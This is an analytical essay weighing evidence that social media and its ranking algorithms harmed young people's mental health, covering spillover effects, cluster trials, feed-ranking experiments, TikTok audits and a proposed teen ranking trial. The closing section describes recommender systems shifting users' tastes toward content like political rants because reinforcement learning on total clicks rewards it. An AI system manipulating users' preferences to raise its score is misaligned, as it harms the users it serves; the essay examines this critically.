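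They ask readers to judge product safety by the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable answer wins, because wrongly calling social media safe would do more harm than wrongly calling it dangerous. That standard is sensible for deciding on an age limit. A writer who cites the history as an established case of AI causing mass harm needs to meet a higher one, because the harm from inaction doesn't make a claim about the past more likely to be true.

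### What a trial of one person leaves out

Sceptics often argue that the effects found in trials are too small to explain the large decline. Felton objects that trials measure what happens when people quit for a few weeks while nearly everyone they know carries on, whereas the historical claim is about people joining along with everyone else and staying for years.

The differences in type and length are easiest to see in the life of a 16-year-old. The historical claim compares these two lives:

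- 14 years without social media, then two years with it
- 16 years without it

A three-week trial compares these:

- 14 years without social media, then two years and three weeks with it
- 14 years without it, two years with it, then three weeks without it

The two teenagers in the trial have almost the same past, so any lasting damage from two years on Instagram would be present in both, and comparing them would not measure it.

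Felton illustrates the difference in scale with a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. A resident who quits alone still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so a trial of individual quitting would understate the effect of the whole building quitting. Felton adds that the comparison is only about scale and doesn't imply that social media is as harmful as smoking.

Felton's formal definitions average the local and global effects over everyone in the population. In the earlier notation, Y(own, peers), the local effect is the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) and the global effect is the average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). Felton defines both in terms of encouraging people to quit. The signs here are the other way round, so that a positive number means social media does harm. It follows that

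global effect = local effect + average of [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The last term is the harm that other people's use does to someone who is offline, which statisticians call a spillover. A trial that recruits scattered individuals can't measure it, however many it recruits.

Felton describes four ways social media might still affect a girl who quits it. Her friends may show posts to her on their phones, so she keeps comparing herself with the people in them. If social media makes her friends anxious, their mood may spread to her, perhaps because they go over their problems together. They may leave her isolated by making plans online or seeing less of each other in person. Finally, institutions such as newspapers may adapt. If bad news is shared more than good news, they may print more of it, and she will read it even without an account.

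These spillovers would all make the global effect larger than the local one, but others can help people who are offline. Felton notes that mass use may push companies to remove harmful content and create demand for products such as time-limit apps. Good moods may also spread, as bad ones may. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52 percent of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted, or feel that people would support them through tough times. If that support is real, their offline friends may benefit too.

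In the three invented cases below, depression scores have an SD of 5 points and higher scores are worse.

| Effect of peers' use on someone offline | Everyone online | One person offline | Everyone offline | Local effect | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 19.7 | 18 | 0.06 SD | 0.40 SD |
| None | 20 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Helpful | 20 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 0.06 SD | −0.10 SD |

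A trial would give the same result in all three cases. Felton's argument therefore makes small trial effects weak evidence against the historical claim, but it doesn't mean they support the claim, which Felton doesn't endorse. The argument also creates a problem for Haidt and Rausch, who use the trials as one of their seven lines of evidence. If trials of quitting alone reveal little about mass adoption, then the trials that favor their view reveal little about it too. Such trials are still the right evidence for a parent deciding about one child, whose friends will stay online whatever the parent decides.

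Felton suggests that if scale matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. The spread of Facebook across American colleges allows a rough check. Dividing the harm from its arrival among the roughly 85 percent of students who joined gives about 0.10 SD per user. The 2018 and 2020 trials, in which people quit Facebook individually, found benefits of 0.09 and 0.06 SD. If spillovers were several times as large as the direct effect, the college figure should be much higher. But early Facebook was a very different product, and the students were young adults with at most a few years' exposure, so this is only weak evidence that spillovers are modest.

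### Students who would pay for everyone to quit

The clearest evidence that spillovers exist comes from economics. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month. According to Haidt and Rausch, the average answers were $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the students were told to assume that most others on campus would give up the apps too, the average answer fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, pay for this to happen. For each app, more than half said they would prefer a world without it.

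If someone demands $50 to give up a product, economists usually infer that the product makes that person better off. That inference can be wrong when people use a product because others do. Suppose a student values a month at $100 if nobody uses Instagram, $80 if everyone does, and $30 if everyone but her does. She would want $50 to quit alone, but would pay $20 for everybody to quit. Haidt and Rausch call this a collective action trap. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) calls the harm to people who stay off the platforms a "negative non-user externality" and concludes that many people use social media because other people do.

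Sunstein also cites a study in which people were happier during a month without Facebook but still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another month. Either the trap or habit could explain why they wanted to be paid.

This is good evidence that quitting alone and quitting together are different experiences. It doesn't show how different they are for mental health, because the students put a price on the apps rather than filling in a depression questionnaire. A student might want TikTok gone because it takes up the evening. The students also had to imagine a campus without these apps, which few of them had ever seen.

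The trap supports the AI argument's divergence claim in one way, because it shows people using products they would rather nobody had. But they would be just as stuck on an Instagram with a chronological feed if all their friends were there. In a survey of Americans aged 18 to 27 by Haidt, Rausch and the Harris Poll, 43 percent wished Snapchat had never been created, compared with 15 percent for YouTube. YouTube relies heavily on recommendations and much less on friends, so dislike of recommenders can't explain the gap by itself. TikTok fits this pattern less well, because it also relies mainly on recommendations but 47 percent wished it had never been created.

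### Trials that change a whole group's use

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups, such as households or school years, to a treatment, so it can include some of the spillovers that ordinary trials miss. Felton cites a recent one in Indonesia as suggestive evidence that larger interventions do more for each person. For that trial, Princeton University and the polling company SMRC recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals who used social media daily or almost daily.

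SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked 399 people to give up social media for a month on their own, 701 to do so together with any other willing adults in their household, and 402 to keep using it. Participants who quit installed an app to block the platforms, and everyone received between 400,000 and 600,000 rupiah. Only 6 percent dropped out.

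The table shows how much each quitting group's average changed over the month, compared with the change in the control group. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Quit alone | Quit with household |
|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | +0.8 | +1.6* |
| Mood | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Sleep quality | +2.5* | +3.9* |
| Anxiety | −2.1 | −2.6* |
| Depression | −2.1 | −1.4 |

The asterisks mark the effects that SMRC reports as statistically significant. Three outcomes were significant in the household group and only one among those who quit alone, and SMRC concludes from this that quitting together has broader benefits. But the household group was much larger, which makes significance easier to reach. SMRC does not report the relevant test, which would compare the two quitting groups directly. Depression, the outcome closest to the historical claim, fell further among those who quit alone.

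The trial may also understate the benefit of quitting together, because only about a third of the other household members complied, according to Felton. But relatives who quit together can hold each other to it, so the household group might do better simply because its members cut down more. The participants were also adults, and for a teenager the people who matter most are probably friends at school.

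A trial in Bradford, in the north of England, is designed to include those friends. Its entry in a public register of clinical trials, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), describes a plan to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 secondary schools. Dan Lewer of the Bradford Institute for Health Research leads the trial with Amy Orben. They will randomise 30 to 36 year groups, with at least one in each school assigned to cut down on social media and at least one to carry on as usual. For six weeks, an app will limit pupils in the groups cutting down to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. The other pupils will install the same app, but it will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety, and the secondary outcomes include depression and wellbeing. The trial is due to finish in May 2027 and has not reported any results.

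4,500 pupils carry less information than 4,500 strangers, because pupils in the same year group resemble each other. The usual correction is

effective sample = number of pupils ÷ [1 + (pupils per group − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two pupils in the same group. With 33 groups of about 136 pupils and a ρ of 0.01, the effective sample is about 1,900. That would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13 SD, or a somewhat smaller one once the analysis takes account of how anxious pupils were at the start. It could therefore easily miss a benefit as small as the one in the 2020 trial of adults, but it should find one of 0.2 SD.

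If the Bradford trial finds a benefit of 0.3 SD, that would be strong evidence that cutting down helps young teenagers, and campaigners would reasonably take it as support for acting on whole year groups. It would not prove that spillovers are large, because younger teenagers may be more sensitive than adults, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations when no pupil cuts down alone. Felton mentions a design that could, in which researchers randomise groups first and then people within each group.

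A result near zero would be evidence against a large, quick benefit from cutting down together. It would be much weaker evidence against harm from having joined social media, since most of the pupils will probably have used it for some time. They will also still be able to use it for an hour a day, and some will have friends or siblings in year groups without the restriction. No result could test the attribution claim, because the app restricts much more than the ranked feed.

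### How a fifth of a standard deviation becomes a third less depression

Haidt and Rausch argue that even the effects measured so far are large enough to matter for a population. They take the average improvement in wellbeing from Burnell's meta-analysis, 0.22 SD, and apply it to the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean better wellbeing. National samples have a mean near 51 and an SD near 7, and researchers have used scores below 41 as a sign of probable clinical depression. Haidt and Rausch conclude that two weeks of reduced use could plausibly lower the rate of clinical depression among young adults by about a third, and that returning to normal use would raise it by half.

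The arithmetic is correct. If scores follow a bell curve, the share below 41 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below

(41 − 51) ÷ 7 = −1.43

which is 7.7 percent. A gain of 0.22 SD moves the cutoff to −1.65, and 5.0 percent lies below that. The table repeats the calculation with the effects that Allcott and colleagues found for quitting Instagram and Facebook, 0.041 and 0.060 SD.

| Improvement | In points on the scale | Share below 41 | Fall in that share |
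|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.7% | |
| 0.041 SD | 0.3 | 7.1% | 7% |
| 0.06 SD | 0.4 | 6.8% | 11% |
| 0.22 SD | 1.5 | 5.0% | 35% |

So the same method gives a fall of a third or a tenth, depending on which trials you trust. Even a tenth would be a good result for something that costs nothing. But only people who were just below the cutoff for depression cross it. After a gain of 1.5 points, someone who scored 40 no longer counts as depressed, but someone who scored 30 still does.

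The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

1. Everyone improves by the same amount. If the benefit goes mainly to people who were already well above the cutoff, the depression rate hardly moves. If it goes mainly to the most distressed, the rate could fall further.
2. Everyone cuts down, including people who would refuse to join a trial.
3. The small trials behind the figure of 0.22 SD are unbiased, and their results, mostly from young adults, apply to the population in question.
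4. A score below 41 on a wellbeing scale means clinical depression, which a doctor would diagnose from an interview and a longer history.
5. The effect of everyone cutting down is the same as the effect of one person doing so. Haidt and Rausch think it would be larger.

Using the calculation to explain the past also requires assuming that joining social media does as much harm as quitting undoes. Haidt and Rausch think joining may do more harm, especially in early puberty, when they expect repeated experiences to have lasting effects on the brain. They cite research by Orben and colleagues that found the strongest links between social media use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

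### Where young people became unhappier

If social media lowered a generation's mental health, the decline should appear where and when young people took it up. Haidt and Rausch point to PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly in only one, South Korea. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries. Few explanations specific to one country could account for such widespread changes.

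A different survey, the Gallup World Poll, shows a much more uneven pattern. It asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of people under 25 in 2006–2011 with those in 2020–2025.

| Region | Change in life rating | Young people who used social media in the past 30 days, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
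| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 96% |
| United Kingdom and Ireland | −0.42 | 100% |
| Western Europe | −0.31 | 96% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90% |

Use is nearly universal in all four regions, but young people's ratings fell steeply in the first and rose in the last. In 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 are happier than they were in 2006–2010.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. PISA covers 15-year-olds over three to six years, while Gallup covers people aged 15 to 24 over more than a decade, with the pandemic at the end. A country's teenagers could have become less satisfied between 2015 and 2018 and still be more satisfied than teenagers there were in 2006. Both surveys mainly measure satisfaction or loneliness, and neither diagnoses mental illness.

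Whether someone used social media at least once in a month is a crude measure, so Helliwell and colleagues also looked at hours. In the 2022 PISA data, teenagers in different regions divided their time online in very similar ways. Heavier use in the United States could explain only 8 percent of the extra decline there among girls and 5 percent among boys. American pupils had not answered the life satisfaction question, so the researchers used the link between use and satisfaction from Britain and Ireland. That link comes from comparing individuals, so the calculation would miss any harm that a whole country's use does to everyone in it.

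A comparison of national averages could pick up that kind of harm. Helliwell and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's average hours on social media and how happy its young people were relative to older people. This is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways, but one would expect to see a relationship if mass use were the main cause.

Haidt and Rausch could reply that the same exposure does more harm in some places than in others. Close families may protect teenagers in Latin America, and economic growth may have hidden the harm elsewhere. Language may also matter, since young people's wellbeing fell less in French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada. But it also fell much less in Britain and Ireland than in North America, so English-language content can't be the whole explanation. The more they allow the effect to vary between cultures,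 the weaker the international pattern becomes as evidence for it. The 23-country trial that Rathje and colleagues are running should help show whether the effect varies.

The Gallup figures also show roughly how large an effect would have to be. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the share of young people who had felt sad for much of the previous day rose from 15 to 25 percent. If sadness follows a bell curve and people report it above some fixed level, that rise corresponds to a shift of the whole curve by about 0.36 SD. In Western Europe the share rose from 14 to 17 percent, a shift of about 0.13 SD, and in Latin America it stayed at 19 percent.

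No single effect size fits the changes in all three regions. An effect of 0.06 SD on everyone would be about a sixth of the change in the first group, and 0.22 SD would be about three-fifths. But 0.22 SD would exceed the whole change in Western Europe, and something else would have had to cancel it out in Latin America.

Helliwell and colleagues suggest that school matters more than social media. Across 47 countries, girls' sense of belonging at school had a correlation of 0.34 with their life satisfaction, compared with −0.08 for hours on social media. For boys, the figures were 0.27 and −0.02. This comparison weakens Haidt and Rausch's argument less than it appears to, because a sense of belonging is close to being a measure of happiness itself and would be expected to correlate strongly with life satisfaction. A factor can also matter a great deal to individuals but explain none of the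 trend if it hasn't changed. If belonging has declined, as the rise in loneliness at school suggests, social media could be one of the reasons.

Some of the apparent rise in mental illness may come from changes in recording. When hospitals adopt new codes or doctors screen more patients, recorded cases rise even if nobody is sicker. Felton, who studied American emergency departments with Han Choi and others, reports that visits for self-harm still rose substantially after accounting for changes in coding. Hospital codes also can't explain the answers to the PISA and Gallup surveys. Changes in recording have probably inflated some of the figures, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole decline in mental health.

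Timing is a harder problem. Felton notes that teenage suicide in the United States began rising around 2008, before the smartphone-based social media that Haidt and Rausch blame had spread among teenagers. The financial crisis also began around then, and economic trouble plausibly harms teenagers' mental health. Jean Twenge has considered 13 alternative explanations and argues that none works. Felton is cautious about ruling out explanations this way, because gradual causes, such as economic change or the spread of social media, have no obvious date at which their effects should appear.

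Causes can also interact, and then there may be no single answer to how much of the rise each one explains. Haidt believes that overprotective parenting and the loss of unsupervised play contributed, as well as social media. Suppose a teenager becomes depressed only if she grew up without unsupervised play and spends her evenings on social media. Removing either cause would have prevented her depression, so it could be attributed entirely to either one.

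## How much of the effect comes from the ranking algorithm

The surveys and the trials of quitting are about whole platforms, which include private messages, like counts and notifications as well as a ranked feed. The effect of a platform therefore has two parts:

effect of the platform = effect of the platform with an unranked feed + effect of ranking the feed

If Facebook lowers well-being by 0.06 SD, ranking could account for none of that or all of it. Ranking could even reduce the harm from 0.10 SD to 0.06 SD, if it hides some of the posts that would have upset people. The effect of ranking includes any harm it does by keeping people on the app for longer than a duller feed would.

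### Which harms could ranking cause?

Ranking is a much more plausible cause of some of the commonly cited harms than of others. This table starts with the least plausible.

| Harm | How it happens without ranking | What ranking could add |
|---|---|---|
| Sextortion | A stranger messages a teenager, obtains sexual images and threatens to publish them | Little, unless the platform suggested the teenager's account to the stranger |
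| Bullying | Classmates post insults or send them in group chats | A bigger audience for a cruel post that gets a lot of comments |
| Social comparison | Friends post flattering pictures of themselves | The most admired pictures first, many of them from strangers |
| Lost sleep | Friends send messages late at night | An endless supply of videos chosen to hold the user's attention |
| Self-harm content | A teenager searches for it, or a friend shares it | More and more of it for someone who lingered on a few such posts |

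Instagram would have nearly the same problem with sextortion if its feed were chronological. Social comparison doesn't depend on ranking either, since Facebook's arrival harmed college students before the site had a ranked feed, though ranking may well make comparison worse.

Ranking is a more plausible cause of lost sleep, because ranked feeds keep people on the apps longer. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that consenting Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed during the 2020 US election spent substantially less time on both platforms. Ranking probably matters most for self-harm content. A teenager whose friends never post about self-harm would rarely see it in a chronological feed, but a recommender can show them any such video that strangers have uploaded.

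Haidt and Rausch estimate that social media directly harms more than ten million American adolescents a year. That figure includes harms from both ends of this table, so even if it is accurate for platforms as a whole, a writer on AI can't attribute all of it to misaligned recommenders.

### Do people want what the ranking shows them?

The divergence claim is easier to test than the attribution claim because researchers can ask people about the posts in their feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 adult Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, mixed the two sets together, and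 asked about each tweet whether the person wanted to see others like it.

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Readers also saw much more anger in the political tweets that the algorithm picked, a difference of 0.75 SD.

A chronological feed is a weak baseline. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted. It was less angry than the ranked feed and made people happier. It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and it reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards the other. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed politer posts from their opponents. But the result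 suggests that a feed can match what people say they want and still be bad for public debate.

In a study of 715 X users, the posts available from accounts people followed reflected their values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), traced the mismatch between users' values and their ranked feeds to replies. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

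Replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but they could still matter if X weighted them heavily. In August 2026 a reply was worth ten times as much as a like. At those weights, replies would earn about 42 percent of the points if all the other interactions were likes. This is a rough guide, since the researchers collected the feeds in autumn 2024, when X may have used different weights.

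Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. Bier said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that X had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times as much weight. The size of that reduction is an insider's claim, but Bier and the researchers agree about the cause.

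The study was observational, so it shows what X amplified but not how a different ranking would have affected users. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people choose how much weight their feed gives to each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds fitted users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. These results don't show whether people would be better off after months of reading such a feed.

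The divergence claim therefore has good support for political posts on X, but much less for the photos and short videos that fill teenagers' feeds on Instagram and TikTok. A 15-year-old may regret two hours of dance videos for reasons unrelated to anger or replies.

### What happens to political hostility when the ranking changes

Most experiments on feed ranking have been about politics, but they are the best evidence that ranking can change how people feel at all.

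Guess and colleagues found no detectable effect of a chronological feed on polarisation or political attitudes over up to three months. The chronological feed showed Facebook and Instagram users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but it showed Facebook users fewer posts with insults and slurs. The effects of some of these changes may have cancelled out.

A more targeted study did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 adult X users in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. In one experiment, the extension moved those posts far down the feed for a week, and in the other it added more of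 them.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The intervals are wide (0.2 to 4.1 and 0.2 to 4.8), so the size of the effects is uncertain, but similar results in opposite directions are fairly convincing. The researchers compare each effect with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation.

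The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of hostile posts and doesn't prove that ranking for engagement promotes them. In an exploratory analysis, they found that hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts in general got more than other posts. The Twitter comparison by Milli and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. The ranked feed had more tweets expressing hostility to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and reading ranked tweets made people feel worse about those opponents.

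Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's actual ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on and of switching it off.

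Switching the ranking on or off did not affect hostility between the parties. But switching it on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, and switching it off did not move them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already chosen.

This asymmetry matters for every experiment that compares ranked and chronological feeds. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, many of which the user may have found through the ranked feed. If a girl started following fitness models because Instagram recommended them, she will still see their posts after researchers turn the ranking off. An experiment that finds no benefit from turning it off may therefore miss harm the ranking had already done. However, the asymmetry may instead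 have arisen because people who had already chosen the chronological feed reacted differently from everyone else. The researchers ruled out differences in age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The longest experiment tested new rankings instead of removing the old one. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 American adults for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared five rankings with the platforms' own. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second also moved down insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts with ones that might surprise partisans or appeal to both parties, and the last added news from reliable outlets.

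On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The p-value was around 0.02 and the study had ten main outcomes, so this would be weak evidence on its own. The result is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post differently.

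The new rankings also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something upsetting. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary for general readers, suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", or that the rankings needed more testing with users. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. So X's own ranking apparently wasn't the best available at keeping people on the site, which counts against accounts of recommenders as near-perfect optimisers.

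### Mood and well-being

Four of these studies measured how people felt. In the table, the ranges in brackets are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published statistics.

| Study | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones, in a single survey | More anger (0.27 SD), anxiety (0.12), sadness (0.09) and happiness (0.12) from ranked tweets |
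| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, or extra ones added, for a week | About 5 points less or more anger and 4 points less or more sadness out of 100 while scrolling; no significant effect afterwards |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on for seven weeks | Well-being lower by 0.033 SD (from 0.101 lower to 0.035 higher) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off for seven weeks | Well-being lower by 0.010 SD (from 0.051 lower to 0.031 higher) |
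| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, for up to six months | Well-being lower by 0.003 SD (from 0.040 lower to 0.034 higher) |

The first two studies measured passing emotions. They show that a feed's content affects people's mood within minutes, and that ranked tweets evoke pleasant feelings as well as unpleasant ones. Only the last two measured well-being over weeks or months, and neither found a significant effect.

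None of these studies reports results for anyone under 18. Milli et al., Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. recruited only adults, and participants in the seven-week X experiment averaged about 50 years old. The studies also provide little evidence about Instagram and none about TikTok.

For adults on X, the results are evidence against a large, quickly reversible harm from ranking. Quitting Facebook in 2020 improved people's emotional state by 0.06 SD, and the interval for switching off X's ranking excludes a benefit that big. The interval for switching the ranking on doesn't exclude a harm, which could be as large as 0.10 SD. This estimate is less precise because only about 1,200 people in the study had been using the chronological feed, but it is the relevant one for teenagers who are new to an app.

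The six-month experiment looks like stronger evidence of no effect than it is. Its extension worked only in desktop browsers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. The people who quit Facebook in 2020 gave up 37 minutes a day there. Suppose that ranking is responsible for all the harm Facebook does, that the new rankings remove it completely, and that harm is proportional to time. The expected benefit is then

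0.06 × 8.5 ÷ 37 ≈ 0.014 SD

The experiment needed an effect of about 0.05 SD to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so it would probably have missed the benefit even if ranking caused all of the harm.

Four of Stray and colleagues' rankings targeted polarisation and the fifth targeted knowledge of the news, so they did not set out to improve well-being either. The extension could also only judge text, so it did not move uncaptioned photos and videos. A ranking like that could hardly help someone who feels bad about her body after looking at pictures.

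### What audits with test accounts show

Researchers can also study a recommender without recruiting participants. In an audit, they create accounts, make them behave in a chosen way and record what the platform recommends. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) reports a week-long audit of TikTok in which the accounts began with searches that either expressed distress or asked for help. Some accounts then engaged with mental health videos, while others avoided them.

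Mental health videos soon filled the feeds of accounts that engaged with them, whichever kind of search the accounts had started with. Accounts that avoided the videos saw far fewer, but always some. Searching for help brought more supportive videos in the short term, but those accounts still got a substantial amount of potentially harmful material, including videos about suicide and self-harm.

Audits test the attribution claim better than trials of quitting do. A test account has no friends and gets no messages, so researchers can be confident that the recommender chose the videos in its feed. The TikTok result is also relevant to divergence, since someone who has just searched for help is unlikely to want videos about self-harm. Researchers could test for eating-disorder content in the same way, with accounts that linger on diet videos.

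An audit can't show harm. A test account can't become depressed, and researchers decide in advance how persistently it watches. To infer harm from exposure, they would need to know how many real teenagers behave like the test accounts, how much of this material those teenagers would have found anyway, and how it affects them. A teenager who watches self-harm videos all evening may already be ill, and the feed may make the illness worse or mostly reflect it.

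Removing all mental health content would have drawbacks too. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews studies in which recommended posts taught people about mental illness and connected them with others who had been through it. In some of the same studies, users said the feed had triggered or worsened their distress. The review adds that such harms may disproportionately affect people with mental illness.

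If so, alarming audits and reassuring averages could both be right. Suppose that 2 percent of teenagers end up with a feed full of self-harm videos, and that this worsens their symptoms by 0.5 SD. The average effect across all teenagers is

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD

None of the experiments above could detect serious harm from the ranking algorithm if it affected only 2 percent of teenagers. In a country with ten million teenagers, that would be 200,000 people. This would be a grave failure of the recommender, but it would explain very little of a generation's decline in mental health.

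### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have assigned teenagers to different rankings and then measured their mental health. Such a trial would be the most direct test of the claim that the ranking algorithm causes the harm.

Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds who already use Instagram and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. Messages, notifications and like counts would work the same way for everyone. One group would keep the current ranking, a second would see recent posts from accounts they follow, and a third would get a ranking trained on which posts teenagers later say they were glad to have seen. The researchers would measure depression, anxiety and sleep at the start, during the trial and some months after it. By the formula used for Australia's age limit, they would need about 6,300 teenagers per group to reliably detect a difference of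 0.05 SD between two groups, or fewer if they adjusted for the measurements taken at the start.

This trial would avoid some of the problems with trials of quitting. Participants who quit Instagram know that they have quit, but many people don't notice a change in ranking. In the experiment with hostile posts, 74 percent said the extension had made no difference to their experience of X. The trial would also be easier to justify ethically, because researchers wouldn't have to encourage any child to join a platform.

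The main obstacle is that researchers would need the company's cooperation, because teenagers mostly use these apps on phones, where browser extensions don't work. They would also need the company's records of everything each teenager saw. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment that put videos reminding people to sleep into a recommendation feed, had only partial records, covering the first 20 videos recommended to each user each day. Because people can open an app several times a day, as many as 80 to 90 percent of those recommendations might already have reflected the effects of a reminder. That made it hard to tell what the feed would have looked like without one.

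Researchers could make the trial more informative by including teenagers who had just opened their first account, before the ranking had influenced whom they follow. They could also assign whole schools to a ranking, so that the result would include the effect of changes in what friends see and share.

The third group, whose feed is trained on teenagers' own later judgments, is important because a chronological feed might help teenagers simply by boring them. If they did better with the chronological feed than with the current ranking, the cause could be that the current ranking is optimized for engagement, or that any well-chosen feed keeps them up late. If the third group's feed did as much harm as the current one, replacing engagement with a better objective would not solve the problem.

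## Whether recommenders change what people want

A recommender that changed its users' tastes would be meeting its target by changing the users instead of serving the tastes they already had. Preference change is therefore the closest of the six claims to the theory of AI risk, but it is easy to confuse with more ordinary effects.

Suppose that a woman who used to watch cooking videos on YouTube now watches mostly ultramarathons. Her feed could have contributed in four ways:

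- *Serving an existing taste.* She already loved distance running, and the system found the videos.
- *Giving information.* She had never heard of ultramarathons but would have liked them all along.
- *Shifting a taste as a side effect.* The system recommended the videos because she was likely to click on them, and watching them made her keener on running.
- *Shifting a taste because it pays.* Training favoured recommending the videos early on because people who become keen on running click more later.

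Her clicks could look the same in all four cases. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) notes that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms, but someone can click on impulse and regret it an hour later without any change in their preferences.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes recommenders shifting users' tastes because doing so serves the systems' objectives. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but doubted that current ones did. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is difficult, so any gain would probably be hard to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from matching existing tastes. Telling someone about a new channel wouldn't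 count as changing their preferences, because it changes only their information.

One respondent pointed to Facebook's notification system, which does use long-run training. Another argued that if television news can change what people want, so can a recommender that leads them to it. That is plausible, but the change would be a side effect.

The most useful answer came in a separate discussion under the forum post *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* The participants dropped the question of whether the algorithm radicalised people "intentionally" and asked whether training would select the same model if extreme videos didn't make people more predictable. One participant guessed that it would, because extreme videos also get immediate clicks.

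### When changing tastes pays

In this literature, an incentive doesn't imply a motive. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its score.

Suppose a system recommends one video tonight and one tomorrow. The user clicks on a cooking video with probability 0.5 and on a political rant with probability 0.3. Showing the user a rant tonight raises the chance that they click on one tomorrow to 0.8, while the chance for cooking stays at 0.5.

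| Tonight | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Rant | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Rant | Cooking | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Rant | Rant | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |

A system that scores each video on the next click shows cooking both nights. It is not rewarded for changing the user's tastes, because tomorrow's clicks don't count towards tonight's score. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize total reward over a whole sequence. If the reward is total clicks, the system should learn to show rants both nights, because this loses 0.2 of a click tonight but gains 0.3 tomorrow.

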